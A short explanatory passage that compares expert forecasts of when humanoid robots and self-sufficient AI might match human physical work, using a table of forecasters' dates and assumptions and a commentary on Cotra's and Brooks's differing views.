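Jensen Huang's forecast for 2026 was the shortest, and by early December humanoids plainly hadn't matched human ability. Other forecasts range from about ten years to never, partly because they concern different things:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not by early 2036 | AI automates its own research, then learns physical work quickly |
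| Jonathan Hurst of Agility | Useful work in homes in about ten years | More training data alone won't be enough |
| Moravec | Human-level robots by 2040 | Computing power sets the pace |
| Binder | No date for human-level AI; output then doubles about yearly once production is automated | An AI that can do any remote job can also run robots, and the hardware is good enough |
| Understanding AI | Many years, "maybe even decades", to overcome the main obstacles | Robots follow the slow path of self-driving cars from demonstration to use |
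| Brooks | Poor dexterity beyond 2036 | Touch needs new hardware and data, and deployment takes decades |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI in about 50 years, possibly never | Physical industries grow slowly, and machines may need a new kind of body |

The events of 2026 support Cotra's assumption about AI research more strongly than her other assumptions. According to Wilbin, she expects AI to surpass the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Her ten-year forecast would then leave only a few years to build the robots, factories and mines. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that companies could make enough robot bodies in that time, but only if a robust and capable design is ready soon.

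Cotra and Brooks could both be right if machines run mines and chip factories without humanlike hands, using equipment that people or AI systems have redesigned for grippers. If the work needs humanlike hands, one of them will be proved wrong by 2036.
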